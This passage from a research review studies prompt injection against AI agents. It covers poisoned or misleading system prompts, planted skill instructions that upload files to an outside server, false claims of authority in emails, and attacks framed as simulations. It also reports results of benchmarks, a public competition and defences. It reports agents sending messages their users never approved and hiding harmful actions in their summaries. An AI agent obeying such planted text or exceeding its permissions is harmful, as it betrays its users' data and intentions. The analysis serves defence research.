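f(sᵖ, x) ≠ f(sᵗ, x) for every x in X.

This definition is very broad. It requires only one changed answer, and the change need not be harmful, so a developer's correction would also count. Their more useful point is that poisoning persists across conversations, while a hostile email usually affects only an agent that reads it.

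To get access, an attacker could break into the application, compromise a software library it uses, or intercept its traffic. The attacker could also publish an application with a poisoned prompt and wait for people to install it.

Guo and Cai tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on tasks such as detecting spam, finding vulnerabilities in code and comparing decimal numbers. One of their four strategies, plainly instructing the model to distort its answers, worked on every model and task. False worked examples mainly affected answers to similar questions, and had a stronger effect when the model could see earlier turns of the conversation. Examples with a correct answer but faulty reasoning worked well on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, less well on large reasoning models, and poorly on a small one. The large reasoning models sometimes worked out the right steps first, then hesitated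 because those steps contradicted the examples.

The researchers graded these effects on a three-level scale instead of giving success rates, so it is hard to tell how large they were.

In tests on DeepSeek-V3, asking the model to think step by step did not help against the faulty-reasoning attack. In the decimal task, the attack failed only when the user spelled out the correct steps in detail. In the code task, the model remained heavily affected even when the user listed possible kinds of vulnerability. Detailed steps are a limited remedy, because a user who can supply them needs the model less.

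The strategy that relied on earlier turns comes closest to a combined attack, because the attacker both puts false examples in the system prompt and sends a few crafted messages at the start of the conversation. The published comparison doesn't include the crafted messages alone, so it can't show whether the two parts had more effect together than separately. None of the tests involved an agent reading a hostile page or email.

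A poisoned prompt may be hard to notice in ordinary use. In *PARASITE*, Pham and Le (2025) altered prompts like those people download from public marketplaces so that models gave wrong answers to chosen questions. With an altered prompt, Llama 2 13B scored 33 out of 100 for accuracy on those questions, compared with 97 with a handwritten prompt. However, its score on other questions also fell, from 85 to 67, which a careful user might notice.

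### Prompts that allow too much or leave something out

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email agents that had to follow a link or block it. Half of the 2,000 model-written emails were phishing emails with real malicious links. On average, the agents accepted 7% of the phishing emails when the system prompt put security first, and 55% when it described an efficient assistant whose main concern was avoiding delays. GPT-4o-mini's rate ranged from under 1% to 97% depending on the prompt.

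A developer could easily write the efficient-assistant prompt with no bad intent. The security-first prompt had a drawback, since it also led the agents to block 57% of genuine emails.

In a separate test, Litvak put security-oriented wording in the system prompt, the user prompt, both or neither. The wording raised the share of phishing that Gemini 3 Flash caught by an average of 32.0 percentage points when it was in the system prompt and 0.9 points when it was in the user prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gains were 37.4 and 10.6 points. Each model caught less phishing when the wording was in both prompts than when it was in the system prompt alone.

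Other studies show the effect of leaving out protective wording. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) compared five system prompts on an agent running GPT-3.5, with the injections in the user's input. The attack success rate ranged from 21% to 95%. The best prompt marked where the user's text began and ended and told the model to ignore instructions inside it. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) rebuilt some popular custom versions of ChatGPT with protective wording in the builder's instructions, and attacks succeeded less often. The warning in the robot experiments worked similarly. *INFUSE* (2026) found that such wording was the most effective single defence it tested, although the wording's effect on utility varied between models.

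A missing limit can lead an agent to take unapproved actions even without an attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 scenarios in which a colleague forwards a message from an outsider and asks for both an internal action that the user has authorised, such as updating a tracker, and a message to the outsider, which the user has not approved. The table shows how often the agent sent the unapproved message.

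| Model | No stated limit | User has stated that external messages need approval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

The emails contained no false claims of authority. The agents appear to have treated permission for one request as permission for both because the requests arrived in the same thread.

In another test, a user gave the agent permission to handle certain requests from a colleague, without explaining what the permission excluded. The colleague then asked for something the permission didn't cover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 29.9% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 32.2% and GPT-5.4 in 36.2%. When the colleague had first made between one and ten legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The agents still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests, so a general reluctance to act doesn't explain the drop.

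The early requests seem to have helped the agents infer what the user meant, but an attacker who controlled those requests might lead an agent to infer broader permission. The test with two requests varied whether the user had stated a limit, and the test with a single colleague varied whether legitimate requests had come before, so both are only indirect evidence about limits missing from a system prompt.

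### The argument for a combined effect

These results make it plausible that a misleading system prompt would help an injection succeed. The argument has four premises:

1. The system prompt sets the standard for what belongs to the task.
2. Agents resist an injection largely because it conflicts with that standard.
3. A misleading system prompt removes the conflict.
4. Many defences also trust the system prompt, so they fail along with the agent.

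Litvak's results are good evidence that the system prompt affects the standard, but the user's request does too. With the same system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B sent an email about half the time when the user had authorised only reading, and almost always when the user had authorised replies.

The evidence is mixed on whether an agent's resistance to an injection depends on the injection conflicting with its instructions. In the task-tampering experiments, agents recognised manipulation more often when an injection requested a different outcome than when it made false statements about the task. *SkillJect* (2026) similarly found that explicit safety instructions helped against recognisable attempts to leak data but were insufficient against injections that fitted the workflow. In 10.9% of the failures in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026), agents explained a malicious instruction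 as a way to fulfil the user's original request, so that reasoning can't account for most of the failures.

Agents can also resist attacks for reasons unrelated to the system prompt. With minimal instructions, the models in Litvak's study blocked 81.2% of a group of carefully prepared phishing emails, presumably because their training had taught them to treat such emails as suspicious.

Litvak's test of a different system prompt on the same emails is the best evidence that a prompt can remove a conflict. This prompt told the models to check whether the sender's address and the link used the same domain, and to treat a match as a sign of legitimacy. Attackers can meet this condition by using one domain for both. Among 281 responses in which a model accepted such an email and gave its reasons, 98% cited the match. In about 10%, the model identified something suspicious but accepted the email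 because the domains matched.

The prompt only asked the models to prioritize the match, but many seem to have checked for little else. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught an average of 94.6% of all phishing emails under the six general prompts and 75.4% under the narrower rule. A rule that is sound for most emails can therefore make an already cautious model miss more phishing.

In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in skills that users install. One skill, for example, told the agent to back up each document to an outside server. To study defences, the researchers asked several models whether they would recommend the altered skills, with or without a policy in the system prompt that authorised the planted action.

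| Model used as a screen | Altered skills recommended without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.6% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 35.3% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 16.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 7.4% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4% | 0.0% |

Schmotz and colleagues count a recommendation under this policy as correct because the policy makes the action legitimate. The same recommendation would be a failure if an attacker or a careless developer had written the policy. In that case, the four models that trusted the policy would have given the user little protection. The other three would have protected the user, but they also rejected the skills when the policy was supposed to be true.

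Defences that don't use the system prompt avoid this weakness. For instance, a defence that tracks where data came from could still block an upload. The argument is therefore strongest for defences that use another model to judge whether an action is appropriate.

### Measuring a combined effect

To test the argument, researchers need to compare four conditions. Let p₁₁ be the rate of harmful actions with both a misleading prompt and an injection, p₁₀ the rate with only the misleading prompt, p₀₁ the rate with only the injection, and p₀₀ the rate with neither. The combined effect, which statisticians call an interaction, is

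p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀.

This is the injection's effect under the misleading prompt, p₁₁ − p₁₀, minus its effect under an accurate one, p₀₁ − p₀₀. If the difference is zero, the effects of the misleading prompt and the injection add up. If it is positive, the misleading prompt makes the injection more effective.

A similar calculation is possible with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails, one neutral and one with a false claim of authority. The user had authorised the assistant either to read only (restrictive delegation) or to reply as well (permissive delegation). The table shows how often the assistant sent an email. SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist injection.

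| Delegation | Email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Restrictive | Claim of authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Permissive | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Permissive | Claim of authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

For Llama, the claim of authority added 4.2 percentage points under restrictive delegation (from 49.8% to 54.0%) but only 0.4 under permissive delegation (from 97.3% to 97.7%). If we treat permissive delegation as the misleading prompt, the difference is −3.8 points, which might suggest that broad permission made the claim less effective.

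Under permissive delegation, the assistant was already sending 97.3% of the time, so the rate could not have risen by 4.2 points as it did under restrictive delegation. Odds, defined as p/(1 − p) for an event with probability p, have no upper limit. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1, and a probability of 90% gives odds of 9. The claim of authority raised the odds of sending from 0.99 to 1.17 under restrictive delegation and from 36.0 to 42.5 under permissive delegation, multiplying them by about 1.18 in both cases.

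Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the odds, which turns this multiplication into addition. On that scale, the claim added about 0.17 under restrictive delegation and 0.16 under permissive delegation, so there was almost no interaction. The permissive figure is imprecise because it comes from a difference of only about 17 emails out of 4,200 (97.3% versus 97.7%).

SecAlign's interaction is −3.0 points. On the log-odds scale it is slightly positive (0.14), but SecAlign's rates are so close to 100% that rounding alone could explain the change in sign.

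Percentage points are better for estimating how many extra harmful actions to expect. Log-odds are often better for testing whether one condition changes the strength of another's effect, especially when some rates are close to 0% or 100%. The choice of scale matters less when an injection lowers the rate under one prompt and raises it under another, because the two effects have opposite signs on either scale.

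The email experiment is only indirect evidence about misleading system prompts, because the researchers varied the user's prompt and kept the system prompt the same. Under permissive delegation, the user had authorised a reply, so sending one was correct. The system prompt allowed the assistant to send emails when appropriate and listed common communication norms as one basis for deciding.

The system prompt's broad wording may have contributed to the high rate of unauthorised emails. The instructions for generating the emails assumed a stricter system prompt, under which the assistant would do only what the user had explicitly asked. Testing the same emails under both system prompts would have shown more directly whether a broad prompt makes a false claim more likely to work.

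### Experiments that vary the system prompt and the hostile material

No available experiment shows that a misleading system prompt and a planted instruction that fits the task have a combined effect larger than the sum of their separate effects. Litvak's study found a large combined effect, but for phishing. The table gives the average share of phishing emails that the 11 models accepted.

| System prompt | Most phishing emails, where the domains usually differ | Phishing emails with matching domains |
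|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 45.1% | 18.8% |
| A match is a sign of legitimacy | 15.4% | 56.9% |

The interaction is 56.9 − 15.4 − 18.8 + 45.1 = 67.8 percentage points, or about 3.2 on the log-odds scale. Acceptance was lower for matching domains under the minimal prompt but higher under the rule, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of scale. The rule helped against most phishing and was misleading only when an attacker could satisfy it.

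The matching group contained only 73 emails, and besides having different domains from the others, they used plausible business scenarios and avoided urgent language. This might explain some of the difference in results, although the models' stated reasons suggest that the rule was a major cause. The emails were also written to deceive people and contained no instructions aimed at an agent. An injection that met a condition in the system prompt might work in the same way, but Litvak did not test one.

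The effect varied greatly between models. Under the rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 6.8% of matching phishing emails, compared with 65.4% of other phishing emails. Qwen 3 caught 94.5% of the matching emails and 97.1% of the others, apparently because it kept checking other details. When the prompt also allowed models to block suspicious emails despite a match, GPT-4o-mini caught 76.7% of matching phishing emails, up from 30.1%, and blocked 8.2% of genuine emails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked 51.9% of genuine emails under the same prompt. Even with this permission, three models still accepted seven to nine of the ten hardest phishing emails.

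Schmotz and colleagues' study of skills addresses this question more directly because it varied the policy while a planted instruction was present. The table shows how often six of the 11 models carried out planted instructions that could be legitimate or harmful depending on the context.

| Model | No policy | Policy authorising the action | Policy warning against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% |
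| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% |

With the authorising policy, seven models followed the planted instructions more often and four less often. The average rate across all 11 rose from 42.5% to 48.4%, and the rate for each of the four Gemini models rose by 18 to 22 percentage points. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's text reports higher rates without a policy than its results table does. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate is 41.0% in the text and 8.6% in the table.

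Opus 4.5 was less likely to obey the skill's instruction when the system prompt authorised the action. One response described both the instruction and the policy as malicious content made to look authoritative. Another pointed out that the policy mentioned the same outside server as the skill. This match was supposed to make the instruction seem legitimate, but Opus treated it as suspicious. This is a clear exception to the claim that a misleading prompt removes the conflict, although it also meant that Opus would have refused a genuine backup policy.

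For OpenAI's coding agent, the researchers put the policy in a project file that the agent reads when it starts, rather than in the system prompt. The results for that agent's models may therefore understate the effect of changing the real system prompt.

The study also lacks a condition with the policy but no planted instruction. The example policy told the agent to back up its files and gave the server's address, so some agents might have used the server without the skill's instruction. With neither the policy nor the instruction, the rate would presumably be zero. For Gemini 3 Flash, the interaction would then be 18.0 points (85.6 − 67.6) minus the rate with the policy alone, so it would be positive only if that rate were below 18%.

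A further experiment gave the skill's author some control over the system prompt, through the short description of each skill that agents load into it before the user's task begins. When the attacker could add a sentence to this description as well as to the skill, the average success rate for three models rose from 46.8% to 64.5%. With the authorising policy also in place, the increase was smaller, from 43.1% to 50.1%. This may be partly because Opus 4.5, one of the three models, treated the policy as suspicious. The experiment did not test the description by itself.

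Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested combinations of attacks on 13 models in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*. Their mixed attack combined injections in the user's prompt and in observations with false entries in the agent's memory. It did not alter the system prompt, so it does not test whether a misleading one makes an injection more likely to work.

The mixed attack succeeded 84.3% of the time on average, compared with 72.7%, 27.6% and 7.9% for its parts. Those three rates add up to 108%, so their sum isn't a sensible prediction. If the parts worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

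1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

Calculating this for each model and averaging the results gives 79%. The actual rate was five points higher, so any combined effect could only be small, even among the attacks that Zhang and colleagues did mix.

A separate test used an altered system prompt with examples that should make the agent use the attacker's tool only when the user's request included a particular trigger. The attack succeeded 42.1% of the time on average, ranging from 4.8% for Mixtral 8x7B to 100% for GPT-4o, while requests without the trigger still worked normally. The altered prompt is designed to work only in combination with the trigger. But the trigger was an arbitrary phrase or string of characters in the user's request, so the result doesn't show that a misleading prompt makes an agent more likely to accept a plausible request in an email.

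*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) studied groups of agents in which one had hostile instructions to persuade the others to take a harmful action while appearing to do its normal job. This led to harm more often than injections in the user's request or in tool results did. The study tested the three methods separately, so it did not measure whether an injection would have worked better with a hostile agent already in the group. Also, the agents that took the harmful actions had honest system prompts, and the misleading text reached them in messages from the hostile agent.

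## How often current agents are diverted

Most of the experiments so far changed one feature of an injection and measured the effect. Several larger tests from 2026 estimate how often attacks succeed overall. Published success rates range from 0% to more than 90%, and much of the variation comes from differences in test design.

### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to divert agents running on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing email in the mailbox. The attacker wants the assistant to mark an email about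 a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the answer. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The rates would have been higher without the concealment requirement. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer met the requirement in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5's answer met it in only 24% of such cases, which implies that Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its official rate.

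The rates also depend on what is counted. Participants could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. Overall, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, but 12.8% of submissions did. The rates are higher still when measured by scenario. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

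Participants could read the whole conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that have to work within one turn of the conversation. An attack spread over several turns might succeed more often. All 13 models date from 2025, and most ran with their extended reasoning turned off.

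After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suggest that an attack able to defeat strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Or perhaps only the best attacks got past Opus, and good attacks work on most models. Only 44 of the rerun attacks had beaten Opus, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern held across the other models.

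One family of attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. An injection therefore doesn't need to be closely tailored to succeed. But the harmful actions were always related to the agent's work, and the researchers did not vary how closely, so the competition can't show how much a closer relation helps an attack.

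### Long tasks in a terminal

*INFUSE* used prepared attacks instead of human contestants and gave agents longer jobs. The 40 tasks included debugging programs, organising files and deploying software. The agent typed one command at a time into an isolated computer. The researchers planted 56 kinds of harmful instruction, such as one to upload a private key, in places such as files, file names and command output. They recorded 41,824 runs under attack with 19 models, 26,220 of them without any defence.

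In the undefended runs, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average according to a language model acting as judge, and 15.4% according to programs that checked for concrete traces, such as a stolen file. By the judge's count, the rate ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview.

The 3.2% rate is misleading because a spending limit cut many of Sonnet's runs short. The programs also found traces of a successful attack in 11.4% of those runs. The next lowest rate was 8.4%, for both GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. People who checked a sample of the judge's decisions found that it tended to miss successful attacks, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs.

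Adding protective wording to the agent's instructions, known as instructional hardening, was the most effective single defence in the main comparison. It reduced the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. The starting rate is high because the researchers tested defences on the tasks where agents were most vulnerable, so the reduction can't be applied to the 19.6% average.

Marking where each observation began and ended reduced the rate to 25.7%, while two filters designed for chatbots left it at about 44%. Hardening raised utility, as scored by the judge, by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B.

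The software around the model may also affect how often attacks succeed. The researchers repeated 456 successful combinations of model, task and attack in Claude Code or Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, and only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of that drop may be chance, since an attack that works once can fail when repeated under identical conditions. Successful attacks in the competition also did not always work a second time on the same model.

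### Capability and resistance

Neither study found that more capable models reliably resist injection better. In the competition, the correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31. This was not statistically significant, because with 13 models the correlation would need to reach about −0.55. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than capability.

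*INFUSE* found a similarly weak correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5, 12.6% on the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a prerequisite for the user's task and carried out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of runs under attack, so users would often have had no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

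Models that took more steps on tasks without an attack tended to be easier to attack, with a correlation of about 0.50. For any given model, though, longer runs were no more likely to be compromised, so run length is probably not the cause. Models that take more steps may differ in other ways, such as how thoroughly they follow the instructions they find.

### Results for newer models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes one of the most recent comparisons. The company tested its own model, Beam, and ten others in the same software, with the same planted message. The message was a request, written as if from the user, to complete the attacker's goal first. The two sets of tasks came from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. The table shows attack success rates for eight of the models, with and without a short policy to ignore instructions in tool results.

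| Model | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo tasks with policy | AgentDyn tasks | AgentDyn tasks with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
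| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

These models can be compared with one another because only the model changed. Their results differ widely, and the policy worked well for most of them. But the test used a single, well-known style of attack, and a model can learn to resist one style without resisting others.

In a second test of Beam, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts at each of 85 indirect injection scenarios, which came from the work of coding agents and personal assistants. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but Reflection AI acknowledges that a persistent search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios.

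The strongest commercial models are harder to compare. Their developers publish safety results in system cards, long reports that accompany a new model. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time and direct ones 0.01%, a nearly 300-fold difference. These results are for GPT-6 Sol, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra may perform differently.

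The clearest comparison of Anthropic's models comes from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of one system card, reports that a single attack attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, about 14% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 18% against Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark, and it applied its Mythos 5 findings to Claude Fable 5 as well. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next system card, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved further.

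Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card for Claude Fable 5.2 also covers prompt injection. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Injection results for one are therefore relevant to the other, unless those safeguards happen to block an attack.

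Comparing system cards is risky even when they come from one company. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5 more robust than Sonnet 4.6 partly using a new benchmark, so the rates in the two models' cards may come from different tests. Likewise, the 18% for Opus 4.6 and the competition's 0.5% for Opus 4.5 don't show that Opus became less secure, because the attacks and scoring were different.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resists the attacks in older benchmarks but not every attack. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in presenting its benchmark as the hardest. However, the benchmark has the advantage of giving models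 from different providers the same kind of task.

These results can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, because OpenAI's 2.87% and Gray Swan's 0.1% come from different tests of earlier models.

### Why published rates differ so much

The tests differ in their attackers, their tasks and their definitions of success.

| Test | Attacker | What counts as success | Success rate |
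|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI, AgentDojo tasks | One fixed message | The agent completes the attacker's goal | 0–43.4% |
| *INFUSE* | Prepared instructions | A model judges that the injection influenced the agent | 3.2–41.9% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, by attempt | People who revise their attacks | A harmful action, usually concealed | 0.5–8.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, by scenario | People who revise their attacks | At least one success in the scenario | 35–100% |

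Some of the highest figures come from small, old models. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as assistants to computer network operators. Without a defence, the assistants chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attacks. Half of the attacks were openly malicious, and half made more plausible claims, such as that a manager had approved a change. Each test ended with the assistant's first choice of tool, so a model had no chance to investigate before acting. The result is a warning about using small models for such work, but it is weak evidence about the strongest models.

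A persistent attacker can achieve a high success rate even against a strong model. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiment, the 96.7% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 45 attempts worked. A test that uses a fixed attack measures whether a model resists something its developer may already have trained it to recognise. An attacker who reads the model's responses can drop what fails and develop what works, so a test that lets the attacker adapt is usually a better guide to security against a determined attacker.

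The competition's adaptive attackers succeeded less often per attempt than some fixed attacks did. Their totals include every failed experiment, while a benchmark of fixed attacks may contain only ones that have already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition, the success rate against Qwen3 VL 235B was 53%, far above any model's rate in the competition.

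Results also depend on the tasks. Unless a task is context-dependent, a model can do well by ignoring every instruction in its observations, which is almost exactly what Reflection AI's policy calls for. The AgentPI and AgentLure benchmarks are built around context-dependent tasks, where this simple strategy doesn't work.

The definition of a successful attack can change which of two models looks safer. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded less often on GPT-5.4 than on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite according to the judge (12.6% against 17.6%), but more often according to the programs (19.6% against 15.3%).

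### From one attempt to many

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Over 200 attempts, the number that Gray Swan allowed against Beam, the chance rises to about 87%.

These figures assume that each attempt is independent of the others, which is doubtful. Suppose an attack on an agent works half the time in 2% of situations and never works in the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who keeps trying in one randomly chosen situation has only about a 2% chance of ever succeeding, because repetition doesn't help in the other 98%.

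The competition allows a rough check. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or an average of 324 per scenario, with a success rate of 0.5%. If the attempts had been independent and evenly spread, the expected share of scenarios with at least one success would be

1 − 0.995³²⁴ ≈ 80%.

The actual share was 35%. Participants could choose their scenarios, so uneven effort explains part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others.

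Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. An attacker who finds a working injection can send it to every user of the same agent, so thousands of agents may fail at once. Attackers also learn from failures. In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, successes rose sharply when participants discovered a widely applicable attack.

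### Attacks on products in use

Estimating how often attacks divert agents in ordinary use also requires knowing how many attacks the agents encounter. Benchmarks can't measure this because the researchers plant every injection themselves.

Demonstrations on real products show that attacks are possible outside a simulation. In *Comment and Control*, Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, used one family of injections to compromise three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The injections arrived through ordinary parts of GitHub, such as comments, and the attacker didn't need to run a server. The danger is realistic because these agents read text that strangers can write. However, researchers carried out the attacks to expose the weakness, and their success is not evidence that criminals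 had used it.

Cross also describes EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak a company's data without any action by the user. Such a vulnerability is serious even if no one exploits it, but a list of vulnerabilities doesn't show how many victims there were. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. This figure doesn't show how many breaches occurred, and expensive incidents may be more likely to become known.

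Planted text on public pages would be stronger evidence of hostile intent than a researcher's demonstration, but it would not establish harm, because an agent might never read the page, or might read it and continue its task. To confirm harm, an investigator would need to link the text to an agent's action, such as making a payment or leaking a file, and show that the user had not wanted the agent to do this.

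Confirmed cases would probably understate the problem, because users may not notice a successful attack. In the competition's email scenario, the user receives a normal summary and finds out about the deadline only after missing it. Even then, the user might think the assistant made an ordinary mistake.

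## Defences, and what they cost when an agent must rely on its surroundings

An agent that ignored everything it read would be very hard to divert, but it couldn't do tasks that depend on what it reads, such as paying an electricity bill. Many defences reduce attack success by making an agent ignore more of what it reads. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on defences and judged that 34 of the methods could not handle context-dependent tasks, because they accept only the user's request as a reason to act. Most defences also assume that the system prompt is trustworthy.

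### Detectors that examine the text

A detector is a classifier that scores how closely text resembles an injection. Software around the agent blocks or removes anything with a high score. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on their 4,200 pairs of emails. Each pair had one neutral email and one with a false claim of authority.

The researchers measured the results with the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If x⁺ is a random email with the false claim, x⁻ is a random neutral email and s is the detector's score, then

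AUROC = P(s(x⁺) > s(x⁻)) + ½ P(s(x⁺) = s(x⁻)).

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.43, so it gave the neutral email the higher score slightly more often than not. Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59.

This is a hard test, because neither version contains phrases like "ignore all instructions" and some of the neutral emails also say a reply from the assistant would be fine. But a better detector would face the same problem if it also read only the email. The claim of authority is false only because the user never gave that authority, and the email doesn't show this.

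Detectors can also block harmless text. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five detectors on ordinary prompts and on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. LakeraGuard rejected 9.1% of the ordinary prompts and 58.5% of the 113, while a detector from ProtectAI rejected 13.8% and 53.9%. The two sets of prompts also differ in other ways. When the researchers removed the suspicious words from the 113 prompts, the rejection rate fell to 23.8% for ProtectAI and 47.7% for LakeraGuard, so the words explain most of the increase for ProtectAI but less than a quarter of it for LakeraGuard.

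An agent that loses a tool result may fail its task. Dhouib and colleagues added the detector Prompt Guard 2 to an agent running Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.5% to 16.1%, but so did the share of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task, from 64.0% to 42.9%. But because these detectors don't use the system prompt, a misleading one can't make them more lenient.

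### Training a model to rank instructions

Instruction hierarchy training teaches a model which instructions to follow when they conflict. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers define levels of privilege and write training examples in which instructions at different levels conflict. They then mark each token's level in the model's input and train the model to follow the instruction with the higher level. In the paper's experiments, the system prompt and the user's request share the top level, and outside data has a lower one.

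SecAlign, one version of this training, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response in a pair relative to the other. The preferred response does the legitimate task, and the other follows the injection.

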